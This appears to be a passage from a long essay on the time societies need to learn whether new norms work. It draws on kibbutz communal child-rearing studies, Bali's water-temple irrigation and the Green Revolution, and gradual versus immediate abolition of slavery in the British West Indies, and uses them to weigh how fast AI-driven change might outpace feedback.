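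Attachment at eighteen months may not predict much about the rest of a child's life. Aviezer and colleagues report that when psychologists assessed kibbutz children again at age five, secure attachment to the mother did not by itself predict any of the outcomes they measured, while secure attachment to the caregiver predicted outcomes including empathy and independence.

The difference appeared again at ages 16 to 18. *A "natural experiment" in childrearing ecologies and adolescents' attachment and separation representations* (2001) compared 131 adolescents and found that those from communal kibbutzim coped less well with imagined separations and more often seemed insecure when they talked about their early relationships. But those who had moved home to sleep before they were six did as well as adolescents from the city.

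Most adults raised this way seem to be fine. Sharabany, Mayseless and colleagues (2001), in *Ecology, childhood experiences, and adult attachment styles of women in the kibbutz*, questioned 152 mothers who had grown up in kibbutzim. Those who had slept communally were as secure as those who had slept at home, though the mothers disapproved of communal sleeping. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran (2020), in *Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood*, surveyed 1,185 people aged 30 to 79, of whom 735 had grown up with communal sleeping. Most of these were about as capable of intimacy as people raised outside the kibbutz, but among people with low self-esteem and poor attachments, the kibbutz group did worse. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran infer that the upbringing did lasting harm to a vulnerable minority. That may be right, but people rated themselves, and only once, so the survey can't show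 what came first.

People raised in the children's houses remember them differently, and on Anderson's reading of Mill their memories matter most. Ofra Yechieli, who lived in Baram's children's house until she was eighteen, says in The Independent's *It worked, but there's simply less idealism around now*, "It worked for me." She made friends there who are closer to her than brothers and sisters. The therapist Ofrit Shapira Berman remembers beautiful days but also nights of "almost pure terror".

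### Why the kibbutzim gave it up

Hardly any of this research existed when most kibbutzim decided to change. Even the communal kibbutzim in the 1994 study voted to change between eight months and two years after the researchers' visits, and many had delayed only because they couldn't yet afford bigger family homes. In a 2001 newsletter article, Sagi and Aviezer describe their research as corroborating "independently occurring social processes". Ideology had weakened, and parents wanted more time with their children. When missiles were falling on Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, parents no longer believed that children were safer sleeping apart.

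Research had some influence. In *Patterns of Attachment of the Second Generation Raised in Communal Nurseries* (2012), a clinician who had visited children's houses for thirty years lists the attachment studies among the reasons for the change. John Bowlby's 1951 report on children deprived of their mothers had also helped persuade kibbutzim to lengthen maternity leave and give mothers a larger part in daily care. Still, it seems that parents ended communal sleeping and that the timing depended largely on money.

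But parents' wishes were partly a response to evidence, and Mill would have seen them as the result of an experiment. A mother who had taken a frightened child back to the children's house every night for three years knew from experience what communal sleeping was like, and many mothers had slept there as children. Women led the campaign to have children sleep at home. *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood* reports that only seven of forty fathers in one kibbutz preferred communal sleeping, all of them over fifty.

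Communal sleeping took so long to end partly because, in the early decades, families who disliked the system could only leave, and the kibbutz lost the people most likely to vote against it. Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002), in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, argue that communal sleeping was "predestined" to end because it betrayed the needs of most parents and children. That is easier to say in hindsight, since the practice had lasted some sixty or seventy years and might have lasted longer if the kibbutzim had stayed poor and devoutly socialist.

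### The minimum time to learn

Suppose the effect people care about appears only L years after they adopt a norm. However clever they are, they can't observe it sooner. If they use each result to design the next norm, each trial must finish before the next can start, so n trials take nL years, plus time for argument and legislation.

Suppose that everything else changes *a* times as fast as before, while people still take just as long to grow up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this kind of asymmetric acceleration. During a trial of L years, the world then goes through *a* × L years' worth of change, measured at the old pace. For the effects of an upbringing on adults, L = 20 is a modest assumption. Parents wait twenty years for their first result at either pace, but if change is ten times as fast, the world changes by 200 years' worth in that time instead of twenty. Three successive trials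 would take sixty years and span 600 years' worth of change.

It would be as if parents in 2026 were receiving the first report on an upbringing that began in 1826. The report could be accurate and still be little help. Findings about one arrangement can fail to apply to another, even in the same period. *Attachment Goes to Court* points out that the kibbutz findings don't settle whether infants of separated parents should spend nights with the parent they don't live with, because unfamiliar watchwomen looked after the kibbutz infants at night. The findings would be an even poorer guide to raising an infant who is comforted within seconds by a machine that uses its mother's voice.

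The 200-year figure exaggerates the problem when most of the change is unrelated to the norm. Two centuries of progress in number theory, for example, would not change how infants spend the night. Housing, working hours and who answers a crying child at night matter much more, and they may change more slowly than technology.

L also depends on which effect we mean. Kibbutz parents could learn within a week that a child was afraid at night, but needed perhaps thirty years to see how that child would treat a baby of her own. Some effects take longer still. *The LifeStories project* follows 432 people who lived in Swiss infant care institutions. Researchers first assessed them between 1958 and 1961, when most were under three, and found that their development was delayed. They saw some again in the early 1970s and returned to the whole group between 2019 and 2021 to learn how their lives had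 turned out.

### Running trials side by side

Reformers can learn faster by running trials in parallel. Suppose they want to know whether communal days and communal nights are good for children. If each trial takes twenty years, trying the four combinations one after another would take eighty, but four groups of kibbutzim could try them all in twenty. The kibbutz movement did part of this without planning to. Some kibbutzim had children sleep at home, which gave Sagi and colleagues a comparison group. They found that infants did well with communal days as long as they slept at home.

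Parallel trials can therefore greatly reduce n, but they do not change L. Even with 260 kibbutzim, it takes twenty years to see how children turn out at twenty. Parallel trials also require someone to think of the right variants in advance and some communities to go without the novelty. If every family gets the same AI companion at the same time, researchers will have no comparison group.

Keeping a trial going for twenty years is hard too. A researcher who set out in the late 1980s to follow infants in communal kibbutzim to adulthood would have seen the members vote to end communal child-rearing within a few years. If change came ten times faster, families would have many more reasons to drop out of a trial before it ended.

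### Early signs and simulations

Early indicators look more promising because they shorten the wait. Sagi and colleagues had a result when the infants were about eighteen months old. At ten times the usual pace, only fifteen years' worth of change would have happened by then, instead of 200.

Anyone who used the infants' attachment to their mothers as an indicator would have expected far more unhappy adults than the later surveys found. An indicator can also miss harm that develops late. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, a study of people adopted from Romanian orphanages, reports emotional problems that emerged late, while earlier work had found that insecure attachment after adoption mostly did not predict worse outcomes. Even researchers who have waited the full L years once, and so know which early signs to trust, must still assume that childhood hasn't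 changed too much in the meantime.

A child's terror at night is bad even if she grows up to be contented, so parents don't need to wait to see how children turn out before acting on it. Kibbutz members had evidence of this terror from the first night but took decades to respond. AI could have helped shorten that part of the delay, for instance by recording how long each cry went unanswered and showing the figures to the members' assembly.

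Simulation could in principle go further. But a model trained on past childhoods will be reliable mainly for new ones that resemble them, and the kibbutz founders were trying something with infants that researchers could not find in 183 other societies. A simulation that ran a child's whole mind at high speed might avoid this problem and cut L to a few weeks. But a child simulated that faithfully might really suffer, so the researchers would still be experimenting on a child.

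### Values that need no trial

Some values don't need testing. We can know that beating children is wrong without raising a generation of beaten children, and Anderson's own later work on emancipation deals with slavery, whose victims had every reason not to wait for a test.

The kibbutz founders' belief in women's equality also seems to belong here. By their own standard the experiment largely failed, because men did not become caregivers and mothers kept the main responsibility for children alongside their jobs. This is a reason to doubt that children's houses bring about equality, but not that equality is worth having.

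The founders' other great ideal was putting the group before oneself, and that ideal did need testing. The writer Avraham Balaban, whom Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran quote, recalled that he could not express his own needs and had to be "a 2-year-old socialist". Many of the founders' children and grandchildren tried to live by the ideal and decided that it was too demanding. The founders had been as sure of it as they were of equality, so they could not have told from their confidence which of the two they needed to test.

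## Balinese water temples and the case for inherited tradition

The kibbutz founders replaced an inherited way of raising children with one they designed themselves. A defender of tradition would say they ignored a much longer experiment, because many generations had already lived by the old way. On this view, rapid change is dangerous because people discard a custom before they understand what it does for them. In a well-known example from the rice terraces of Bali, the Indonesian government overrode an old planting system in the 1970s, and harvests collapsed some years later.

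### How the temples timed the water

Rivers feed the terraces through weirs, tunnels and canals. Farmers who share a water source belong to a subak, an association of perhaps 50 to 400 members. Subaks have existed since the eleventh century. Their members take part in rites at water temples near the weirs and canals. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing went to Bali in 1979 to study these temples. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes a weir that supplies ten subaks farming 350 hectares. Once a year, representatives of the ten subaks meet at a temple and agree on when to plant.

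Balinese rice farmers have to balance sharing water against controlling pests. Rice needs the most water at the start, when farmers soak the dry fields, so the rivers can't supply everyone if all the farmers plant at once. But if neighbours plant at different times, rats, insects and plant diseases can always find a growing crop nearby. When a large enough area lies fallow at the same time, the pests starve. Lansing and Miller put losses to pests at about 1 per cent when farmers synchronise their harvests and at more than 50 per cent when they crop continually.

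Upstream farmers have first claim on the water, so it is less obvious why they would share it. Lansing and Miller explain this with a game for two farmers. Suppose a full harvest is 100 sacks. If both plant at the same time, the upstream farmer gets 100 sacks and the downstream farmer, who is short of water, gets 70. If they plant at different times, pests take 50 sacks from each. Both therefore prefer to plant together and only need someone to name the date, which a temple can do without police.

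If pests take only 20 sacks from each, however, the downstream farmer does better by planting at a different time, while the upstream farmer still wants to plant at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do. They plant together about half the time and harvest an average of 165 sacks between them, although they would get 170 if they always planted together. The upstream farmer can solve this by passing on some water, so the threat of pests gives him a selfish reason to share it. Consistent with this account, farmers in upstream subaks mostly worried about pests in a 1998 survey, while those in downstream subaks mostly worried about water.

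### The Green Revolution in Bali

In the early 1970s Indonesia was struggling to grow enough rice and adopted the methods of the Green Revolution, an international effort to raise harvests with new crop varieties, fertilisers and pesticides. In Bali the government ordered farmers to plant fast-growing rice two or three times a year. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 per cent of the terraces in south-central Bali. The temples still held their ceremonies but no longer set the planting schedule.

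Yields rose dramatically at first, according to *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution* (Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo). Then water ran short and pests multiplied. According to *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* (Ludwig and Poliseli, 2018), brown planthoppers ravaged the first rice variety, so farmers switched to one that resisted them. A virus attacked that variety, and a fungus attacked its replacement. Harvests fell steeply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost almost their entire crop.

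Farmers asked for the old schedules back, but Wei and colleagues report that experts on the irrigation project put this down to religious conservatism. District offices had reported exploding pest populations soon after the new rules came in, but officials began to recognise what the temples did only about ten years later, in the mid-1980s.

Lansing thought the farmers were right, and he and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model to test this. It simulated rainfall, river flow, rice growth and the spread of pests, month by month, for 172 subaks along two rivers. Its predictions for two harvests in 1989 correlated at about 0.90 with the actual yields. They then used the model to compare seven ways of organising the planting. When every subak chose its own schedule, pests did the most damage and the average yield was 4.9 tons per hectare. The water shortage was worst when all the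 subaks followed one schedule. The temples' arrangement, with fourteen schedules, performed best. The Boston Globe's 1994 story *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail* reports that the Asian Development Bank, which had largely ignored Lansing until he had a model, admitted its error.

In the model, such an arrangement could also arise without a planner. Each simulated subak started with a random schedule and, at the end of every year, copied the schedule of the best of its four nearest neighbours if that neighbour had harvested more. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settled into a pattern much like the temples' real one. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result on a grid of 10,000 farms, where harvests came close to their maximum after about ten crops, or five years. The patches of farms that planted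 together closely matched those in satellite images. When farmers copied a random neighbour instead of the most successful one, harvests were worse. So a good schedule for a whole region can emerge even if farmers copy only their neighbours, and it may take years rather than centuries.

People who hope that AI will shorten feedback delays can also cite Lansing and Kremer, who compared seven arrangements in simulation, without risking real harvests. But they could measure success in tons, and they knew roughly how rice, water and pests behave, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of how a new kind of childhood would turn out.

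### Lansing's critics

Historians and anthropologists have questioned how far farmers managed the water themselves. In *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management*, Schulte Nordholt (2010) argues from archives and fieldwork in one former kingdom that large-scale irrigation depended largely on its rulers. In *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, Hauser-Schäublin (2012) also sees a role for lords, doubts that subaks kept the same form for 900 years, and accuses Lansing of choosing and reading sources to fit his theory. If these critics are right, planning from above shaped the system more than Lansing allows. *Coordination in Irrigation Systems*, which re-analyses the original model, finds that the simulated subaks' ability to organise themselves is sensitive to assumptions about pests and how farmers make decisions.

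The harvest failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. The government changed the seeds, the chemicals, the number of crops and the schedule at about the same time, and pesticides kill planthoppers as well as the insects that eat them. Hauser-Schäublin quotes the anthropologist Andrew Vayda as saying that the two main insect pests after the Green Revolution had been much less of a threat before it. Poffenberger and Zurbuchen, who studied Balinese farming in the 1970s, even reported that farmers traditionally controlled such insects by staggering their planting.

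Lansing replies that surveys in Balinese fields in the 1990s found fewer pests of every kind where subaks left their land fallow at the same time. This supports the idea that coordinated fallowing controls pests, but we still can't tell how much of the collapse came from losing the temples' schedule and how much from the rest of the programme.

### Burke, Hayek and Henrich

Edmund Burke made the classic case for inherited custom in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), where he attacked the revolutionaries for redesigning their country from first principles. He wrote that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have learned over the ages. He accepted reform but favored gradualism, the view that norms should change in small steps, slowly enough that "the effect of each step is watched" and can guide the next. He also recognized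 that feedback can be delayed, warning that "the real effects of moral causes are not always immediate", so a reform may start badly and turn out well, or the reverse.

Gradualism would probably have helped in Bali. If the government had tried continuous planting in one valley for five or ten years, it might well have stopped when the pests arrived. But a smaller trial could have been misleading. The first farmer to plant three crops a year might have done very well, because his neighbours' fallow fields would have kept the pests down. The harm would have appeared only after many others had copied him. Likewise, the first child in a street to have an AI companion may be fine because the other children still come round to play.

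The economist Friedrich Hayek was more concerned with knowledge that nobody can write down. People follow many rules they can't state, much as a child speaks grammatically before learning any grammar. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later books, he argued that such rules spread because the groups that followed them did well, often without anyone knowing why. Reformers who ask for the reason behind each rule will therefore get some poor answers and may abolish rules that work. In Bali, officials saw rites for a lake goddess and did not recognize their role in controlling pests. Yet Hayek also wrote an essay on why he was not a conservative. He wanted people to be free to break most customs if they accepted the disapproval, so that groups could follow different rules and the better ones could spread.

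The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected practices that work for reasons their users do not know. One of his best examples, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is the processing of bitter manioc, a root that can poison people with cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who only boiled the root would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, but the remaining cyanide would harm people over years. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the full method, and Henrich reports that chronic poisoning is still a serious problem in Africa.

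The manioc example supports the speed argument better than the Balinese one does, because the harm from skipping a preparation step appears years later. Cooks who changed their recipe every few months would have little chance of connecting an illness with the step they had dropped.

Bali doesn't fit Henrich's pattern very well, because the farmers seem to have understood why their system worked. Ludwig and Poliseli argue that the Balinese had identified how water, fallow periods and pests interact, and the farmers' survey answers support this. Officials could have learned much of this by asking the farmers. We need to defer to a custom only when nobody can explain it and there is some reason to think it works.

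Age alone isn't a good reason to trust a custom. Footbinding lasted about as long as Bali's subaks, or irrigation associations, have, and it persisted regardless of the pain it caused six-year-old girls. In Bali, the people who agreed on the irrigation schedule also ate the rice, and in one survey 39 of 40 farmers said their harvest was about the same as their neighbours'. A long history is better evidence for a custom if the people who bear its costs have had the power to change it. Where they have not, changing the custom in small, tested steps also prolongs their suffering, as it did for people who remained enslaved while reformers debated gradual emancipation.

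### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson has used ideas like these to argue that modern culture as a whole is going wrong. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car. Whether it stays on the road depends on its speed, on how winding and bumpy the road is, and on how quickly and accurately the driver sees, decides and steers. If enough of these get worse together, the car will crash. Hanson thinks natural selection keeps cultures on the road, but only if there are enough different cultures, under strong enough selection pressure, for how fast their surroundings change and their norms drift.

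On his account, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three hundred years ago. War, famine and disease were frequent, and when one culture's norms went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. Today a culture's surroundings change much faster, and people most admire the activists who change norms. Elites everywhere share much the same culture, and peace and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die out. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others.

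A rough calculation shows how slowly that pressure can work. Suppose families with a certain norm raise 10 per cent more children per generation than others, and all children keep their parents' norms. If these families start as 1 per cent of the population, they will take about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years, to become half of it. Few norms in a modern society stay the same for even a tenth of that time. Such slow selection also weakens the case for tradition, since many customs that people call ancient are only a few centuries old and would hardly have been tested.

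Some groups grow much faster. Hanson says the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have been doubling every twenty years, and he expects groups like them to dominate the world in a few centuries. At that rate, 400,000 Amish would become 13 billion in three hundred years. But Amish children may leave, or the Amish may change as their numbers grow, and few trends last that long.

Hanson does not think technology has the same problem. A shop can try a new way of stacking its shelves and find out within a month whether it pays, but a new norm about marriage is not something one couple can test alone, because it consists largely of how other people treat them. Hanson argues that people can find out how well such a norm works only after whole communities that share it grow or die out.

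In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson adds that larger cultures provide more data about techniques but less about shared norms. Suppose a thousand villages, each with its own marriage customs, merge into one nation with a single custom. If one farmer invents a better plough, all the villages can now try it, but there is only one marriage custom left to observe. Hanson thinks, and Burke would largely have agreed, that modern people saw their tools improving, gave reasoning too much of the credit and practice too little, and so trusted reasoning about norms as well.

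The theory also affects Hanson's reply that human culture would change pretty fast even without AI. He now says that for well over a century it has been changing too fast for selection to correct it. The two claims are consistent, and both support the continuity claim. But if letting earlier descendants change their values has gone as badly as he thinks, it is a poor precedent for letting AIs change theirs. Hanson grants that AIs might restore some selection pressure if they are free to develop their own cultures. However, selection among AI agents might favour norms that are bad for humans.

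### Survival, copying and ends

The blog post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would be lost, and that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop a Christian one from replacing it. He also argues that anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist.

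That is a good reason to care about survival, but survival doesn't measure how good a norm is. A culture that keeps girls out of school and marries them off at fifteen may outgrow its neighbours by producing many children, but that wouldn't show that it treats girls well. A lasting arrangement also need not be the best available, even by its own standards. The two farmers could keep guessing each other's planting dates forever and lose five sacks a year. Gandica (2021), in *Bali's ancient rice terraces*, also found two equilibria in a later model of the subaks, so a pattern can be stable without being the only one possible.

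Some of Hanson's readers object that ideas can compete for people's minds without whole cultures dying. The models of Bali support this objection. No simulated subak starves, and bad schedules disappear because farmers copy more successful neighbours. Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, treat this kind of copying as a form of natural selection. They add that copying can't always explain the spread of behaviour that benefits a group at the individual's expense, and that selection between groups may explain it in those cases. Hanson accepts that people copy elites, but he thinks the signs of status they use to choose whom to copy are drifting too.

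Copying works well for planting because farmers agree on what they want and can compare harvests every few months. Parents who copy the way a film star raises her children may have to wait twenty years to see the result, and may then disagree about whether it is good. When change is faster, more parents will have copied her before anyone knows the result.

Bali is also mainly a case about technique. The engineers and the farmers both wanted more rice, and they disagreed about how to get it. The temples did support a norm of sharing, which looks more like a value, but it survived at least partly because pests gave upstream farmers a selfish reason to share water with farmers downstream. A safe pesticide that killed every pest would remove that reason. The Balinese would then have to decide whether they valued sharing for its own sake, and their long record of good harvests would not settle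 that question.

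## Gradual and immediate emancipation in the British West Indies

Burke wanted reformers to watch the effect of each step before taking the next, and Britain roughly followed this approach when it ended slavery in most of its Caribbean colonies. On 1 August 1834 the enslaved people there became "apprentices", who had to keep working for their former owners for several more years. Antigua skipped this stage and freed about 30,000 people outright on the same day. Both policies were in force for the next four years, so we can compare them to see what the delay achieved and what harm it did.

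### Apprentices and free labourers

According to EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, former field workers under apprenticeship owed their masters forty and a half hours of unpaid work a week until 1840, while servants and skilled workers were to serve until 1838. Plantation work had usually lasted from dawn to dusk, six days a week, so field workers now had a little over thirty of those hours left for paid work. Defenders called apprenticeship a preparation for freedom. It also compensated the owners, who received £20 million from Parliament and took part of the remaining value of their slaves in labour.

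Nobody had consulted the apprentices about the terms. In Trinidad they gathered on the first day to protest, saying they would not serve six years, and on St Kitts so many refused to work that the governor declared martial law. In British Guiana, apprentices met peacefully in a churchyard and raised a flag, and the authorities hanged a man called Damon as their leader.

In Antigua, where black and mixed-race people outnumbered whites by about fourteen to one, some ships left harbour on 31 July because the people on board feared for the island. The freed people spent the next day, a Friday, in churches and chapels, and most were back in the fields on Monday. On one estate they would not start work until the owner told them "what the bargain would be". The militia had kept guard every Christmas for nearly a century, but that year the governor decided not to call it out. One estate manager,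 who used to lie awake planning to scare off attackers by putting on a white sheet and shouting "ghost", now slept soundly.

These stories come from *Emancipation in the West Indies* (1838), by James Thome and Horace Kimball, whom the American Anti-Slavery Society sent to the Caribbean for six months to collect evidence for immediate emancipation. Benjamin Weber (2007), in a thesis also called *Emancipation in the West Indies*, compared Thome's manuscript with the printed book. He found that the book's editor, Theodore Weld, had cut the manuscript heavily, removing much of the moral outrage and stressing practical and economic benefits. Most of the book's witnesses on safety and costs were planters, managers, officials and missionaries, whose testimony is more reliable about their own fears than about whether their workers were content.

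One estate's expenses fell from £1,371 in the last year of slavery to £822 in 1835. Thome and Kimball took this as evidence that free labour was cheaper, but the owner had probably saved much of that money by no longer feeding and clothing the workers, who now had to manage on low wages. The historian Natasha Lightfoot explains in *Troubling Freedom* (2015) that they had little choice, because planters owned nearly all the land and a new contract law tied workers' cottages to their jobs.

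Thome and Kimball went to Barbados to see apprenticeship at its best and to Jamaica to see it at its worst. Even in Barbados, they judged that it did nothing to prepare people for freedom and made masters and apprentices hostile to each other. In Jamaica, planters and magistrates had defeated most of the law's protections, and apprentices who displeased them could end up in a chain gang or on a treadmill.

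Antigua also differed from Jamaica in that more of its owners lived on the island, its assembly had chosen immediate freedom, and freed people had few places to go. Barbados, which was just as crowded, is a fairer comparison, and its apprentices gained nothing that the Antiguans lacked. In 1838 the remaining colonies freed everyone in a single day, again without a revolt. A gradualist can credit the four years of preparation, but would have to explain why Antiguans had managed without it.

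Apprenticeship ended two years early for field workers, mainly because of pressure from both sides of the Atlantic. The Quaker Joseph Sturge toured the islands and helped to publish the story of James Williams, a young Jamaican apprentice whose masters had repeatedly had him flogged and put on the treadmill. Parliament received many petitions. In May 1838 the House of Commons voted, by a majority of three, to end apprenticeship, but the government refused to act on the vote. In the islands, servants and craftsmen were due for release that August, and field workers were unlikely to labour quietly beside them for two more years. The colonial assemblies gave up the system one after another.

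### The cost in years

Writers at the time usually spoke of 800,000 slaves, as Charles Hodge did in *West India Emancipation*. That figure covers the whole empire, including Mauritius and the Cape, but only about 665,000 lived in the Caribbean in 1834. Subtracting 30,000 for Antigua and perhaps 80,000 for children under six, whom the law freed at once, leaves about 555,000 people who became apprentices. Their four years of apprenticeship amounted to roughly 2.2 million person-years of unfreedom. If four-fifths of them were field workers, the original schedule would have meant about 3.1 million, so ending apprenticeship early spared the apprentices about 900,000 person-years.

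A year of apprenticeship was less bad than a year of slavery, at least on paper. But if 2 per cent of apprentices died each year, more than 40,000 died before they were freed.

The delay before 1834 did far more harm. The first well-known demand for immediate abolition appeared in 1824, and around 700,000 people spent the next ten years in full slavery, a total of seven million person-years. Campaigners' caution may explain some of this delay, but it cannot be assumed to explain all of it, because nobody can know whether Parliament could have been persuaded to act in 1824.

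### Heyrick and King on being told to wait

In 1824 the English Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick called for immediate emancipation in her pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807, and leading abolitionists had assumed that slavery itself would then fade away. When it did not, they petitioned for gradual emancipation. Heyrick's pamphlet is the classic statement of the urgency objection, that slow reform leaves the victims of a present wrong suffering while others deliberate.

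Heyrick's opponents said that slaves were not ready for freedom, just as nobody would set a banquet before a starving man or take a prisoner straight from a dark dungeon into the midday sun. Heyrick asked whether a rescue from the jaws of a shark should also be gradual. She argued that if slavery had degraded people, as the gradualists admitted, keeping them in it would not cure them, any more than keeping a man in a plague house would teach him to enjoy fresh air. She was especially angry that some plans would free only children not yet born and give nothing to the people who had suffered most.

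She also thought delay changed the people doing the deliberating. A public that has just learned of a horror is ready to act, but if it agrees to tolerate the horror for a year, it can come to tolerate it indefinitely. Talk of gradual emancipation, she wrote, would "beget a gradual indifference to emancipation itself". Her argument is a problem for anyone who treats extra years simply as time to think, since people may spend them getting used to the wrong.

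Heyrick did not want to wait for Parliament either. She asked readers to stop buying West Indian sugar and claimed that slavery would end if a tenth of the country did so. That was far too hopeful, but the boycott gave ordinary people a way to act against slavery while politicians argued.

Martin Luther King made the same objection in 1963, in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail". Eight white Alabama clergymen had called the demonstrations against segregation untimely. King replied that black Americans had heard the word "wait" for years and that it "has almost always meant 'Never'". He also rejected the idea that time by itself cures injustice, writing that time is neutral and people can use it well or badly.

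King did accept some delays. He reports in the letter that his movement twice postponed its protests to avoid interfering with Birmingham's mayoral election. He also wanted negotiation. He meant the protests to start that deliberation by creating enough tension that a city which had refused to negotiate would have to.

### What emancipation taught, and whom

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has used abolition to ask how people learn that a moral belief is wrong. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, one of her lectures opens with John Newton, the author of "Amazing Grace", who had commanded slave ships without scruples although he was very religious. He came to see the trade with horror only later, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it. He had more than thirty years to reflect between giving up the sea in 1754 and publishing his attack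 on the trade in 1788, much of that time as a clergyman, but it seems to have taken the abolitionist movement to make him reconsider.

Even careful thinkers could misjudge how quickly slavery should end. In 1781 the French philosopher Condorcet argued that slavery violated people's rights, but he worried that abolition would ruin owners and collapse the economy, and he proposed a transition that would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson attributes the difference to bias, saying that Condorcet could imagine the losses of people like himself much more vividly than the losses of Africans in the colonies.

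Anderson's remedy is to judge a moral change by the process behind it. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she names two processes that give us reason to trust the result: reducing bias and trying out new ways of living. Argument among the powerful is a poor way to reduce their bias. *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), another of her talks, adds what she calls contention, which includes protest, lawsuits and revolution as well as argument. She points out in the interview that slaves kept escaping to the American North while no free workers went south to become slaves, which was better evidence about slavery than the slaveholders' many arguments.

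Emancipation then became a series of experiments with free labour, in Haiti and the United States as well as Jamaica. The freed people helped decide what the experiments were about. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that by contesting the terms of their work they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them because of moral argument alone. They also partly corrected racist beliefs about themselves. The Antiguans who stood with their hoes until they had heard the terms were contesting their work on a small scale.

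Other people drew different lessons from the same events. In Jamaica many freed people left the estates to farm for themselves. *On the British Slave Trade, Abolitionism, and Amnesia* (RealClearBooks, 2019) describes how this cut the sugar estates' profits, and how free labour proved more expensive and less reliable. By 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle was mocking emancipation as a failure. But if families preferred growing their own food to working for estate wages, a fall in sugar exports shows how much of the earlier output had depended on force. Someone who judged emancipation by sugar output would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from those families.

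So more time alone would not have taught the planters. A gradual reform is supposed to let people learn from each step, but Parliament set the end dates of apprenticeship in advance, regardless of how the apprentices fared. The planters also gained from every year of unpaid labour, so they had little reason to notice evidence that apprenticeship was unnecessary.

### Wrongs nobody has noticed

Heyrick and King fought wrongs they recognised. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that our own society is probably committing at least one moral catastrophe it has not recognised, by which he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which responsibility is widespread.

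He gives two arguments. The first is that nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right, and it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right. The second is that there are many ways to go wrong. A society might be mistaken about animals, prisons, foreign poverty or something nobody has raised yet. If we are 95 per cent sure of being right on each of fifteen independent questions, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent.

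That figure depends heavily on the assumed confidence. With 99 per cent confidence on each question, the chance of being right on all of them rises to 86 per cent. The questions may also not be independent, since a society with good moral judgement on one is more likely to have it on the next. Williams thinks his numbers are conservative, partly because some errors are mutually exclusive, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, so their probabilities add. The historical argument seems stronger because it doesn't rely on invented probabilities.

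If Williams is right, the speed argument omits the victims of mistakes we already make, who suffer for longer when change is slow. It covers only the new mistakes that fast change would leave uncorrected. An AI-driven change that ended an existing wrong in three years instead of sixty would spare its victims fifty-seven years of it.

Williams recommends faster learning, in ethics as well as science, and institutions that can act quickly on what people learn. He suggests, for example, that laws should expire unless people who have lived under them choose to keep them. He thinks this work deserves sacrifices on the scale of a war. He does not recommend simply changing faster, because he notes that until people know what they are doing wrong, random changes are as likely to make things worse. Caution can't cover every risk either, because a country may be fighting too many wars or too few, and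 money spent on addressing one possible wrong is not available for another.

### When waiting is worth it

Waiting *T* years to end a wrong that does harm *h* each year is justified only if the wait reduces the expected harm from error by more than *h* × *T*. This reduction is the fall in the probability of a serious error multiplied by the harm the error would do.

Apprenticeship in the West Indies made 555,000 people wait four years for freedom, a total of about 2.2 million person-years. Suppose that immediate freedom carried a 10 per cent chance of a war that would kill 50,000 people, each of whom would otherwise have lived thirty more years. The war would take 1.5 million years of life. If apprenticeship halved the risk, it saved an expected 75,000 of those years. Even if a year of lost life is counted as ten times as bad as a year of apprenticeship, that benefit equals 750,000 years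 of apprenticeship, about a third of the time spent waiting.

Now suppose a country is deciding whether to give AI companions to a million small children. The companions would relieve the loneliness of 20,000 of them, so waiting five years would mean 100,000 more child-years of loneliness. But there is a 20 per cent chance that the companions would leave 200,000 children worse at friendship for forty years, which is eight million person-years of harm. If a five-year trial in a few towns cuts that risk to 10 per cent, it averts an expected 800,000 person-years of harm, eight times the harm caused by waiting.

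The second answer depends on how much the trial reveals. If watching small children for five years reveals so little that the risk falls only to 19 per cent, waiting averts 80,000 but leads to 100,000. Apprenticeship was an extreme case of this weakness, because it taught people little about how to make freedom work.

A wait that meets the condition may still be worse than a shorter one. If most of what a trial can show appears in its first year, the other four years mostly add harm. The condition also adds up harms to different people, which Heyrick would have objected to. She thought the planters' losses should not "weigh a feather" against a slave's right to liberty. The West Indian calculation leaves out those losses, consistent with her view, and waiting still doesn't meet the condition.

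### Backlash, reversal and untried values

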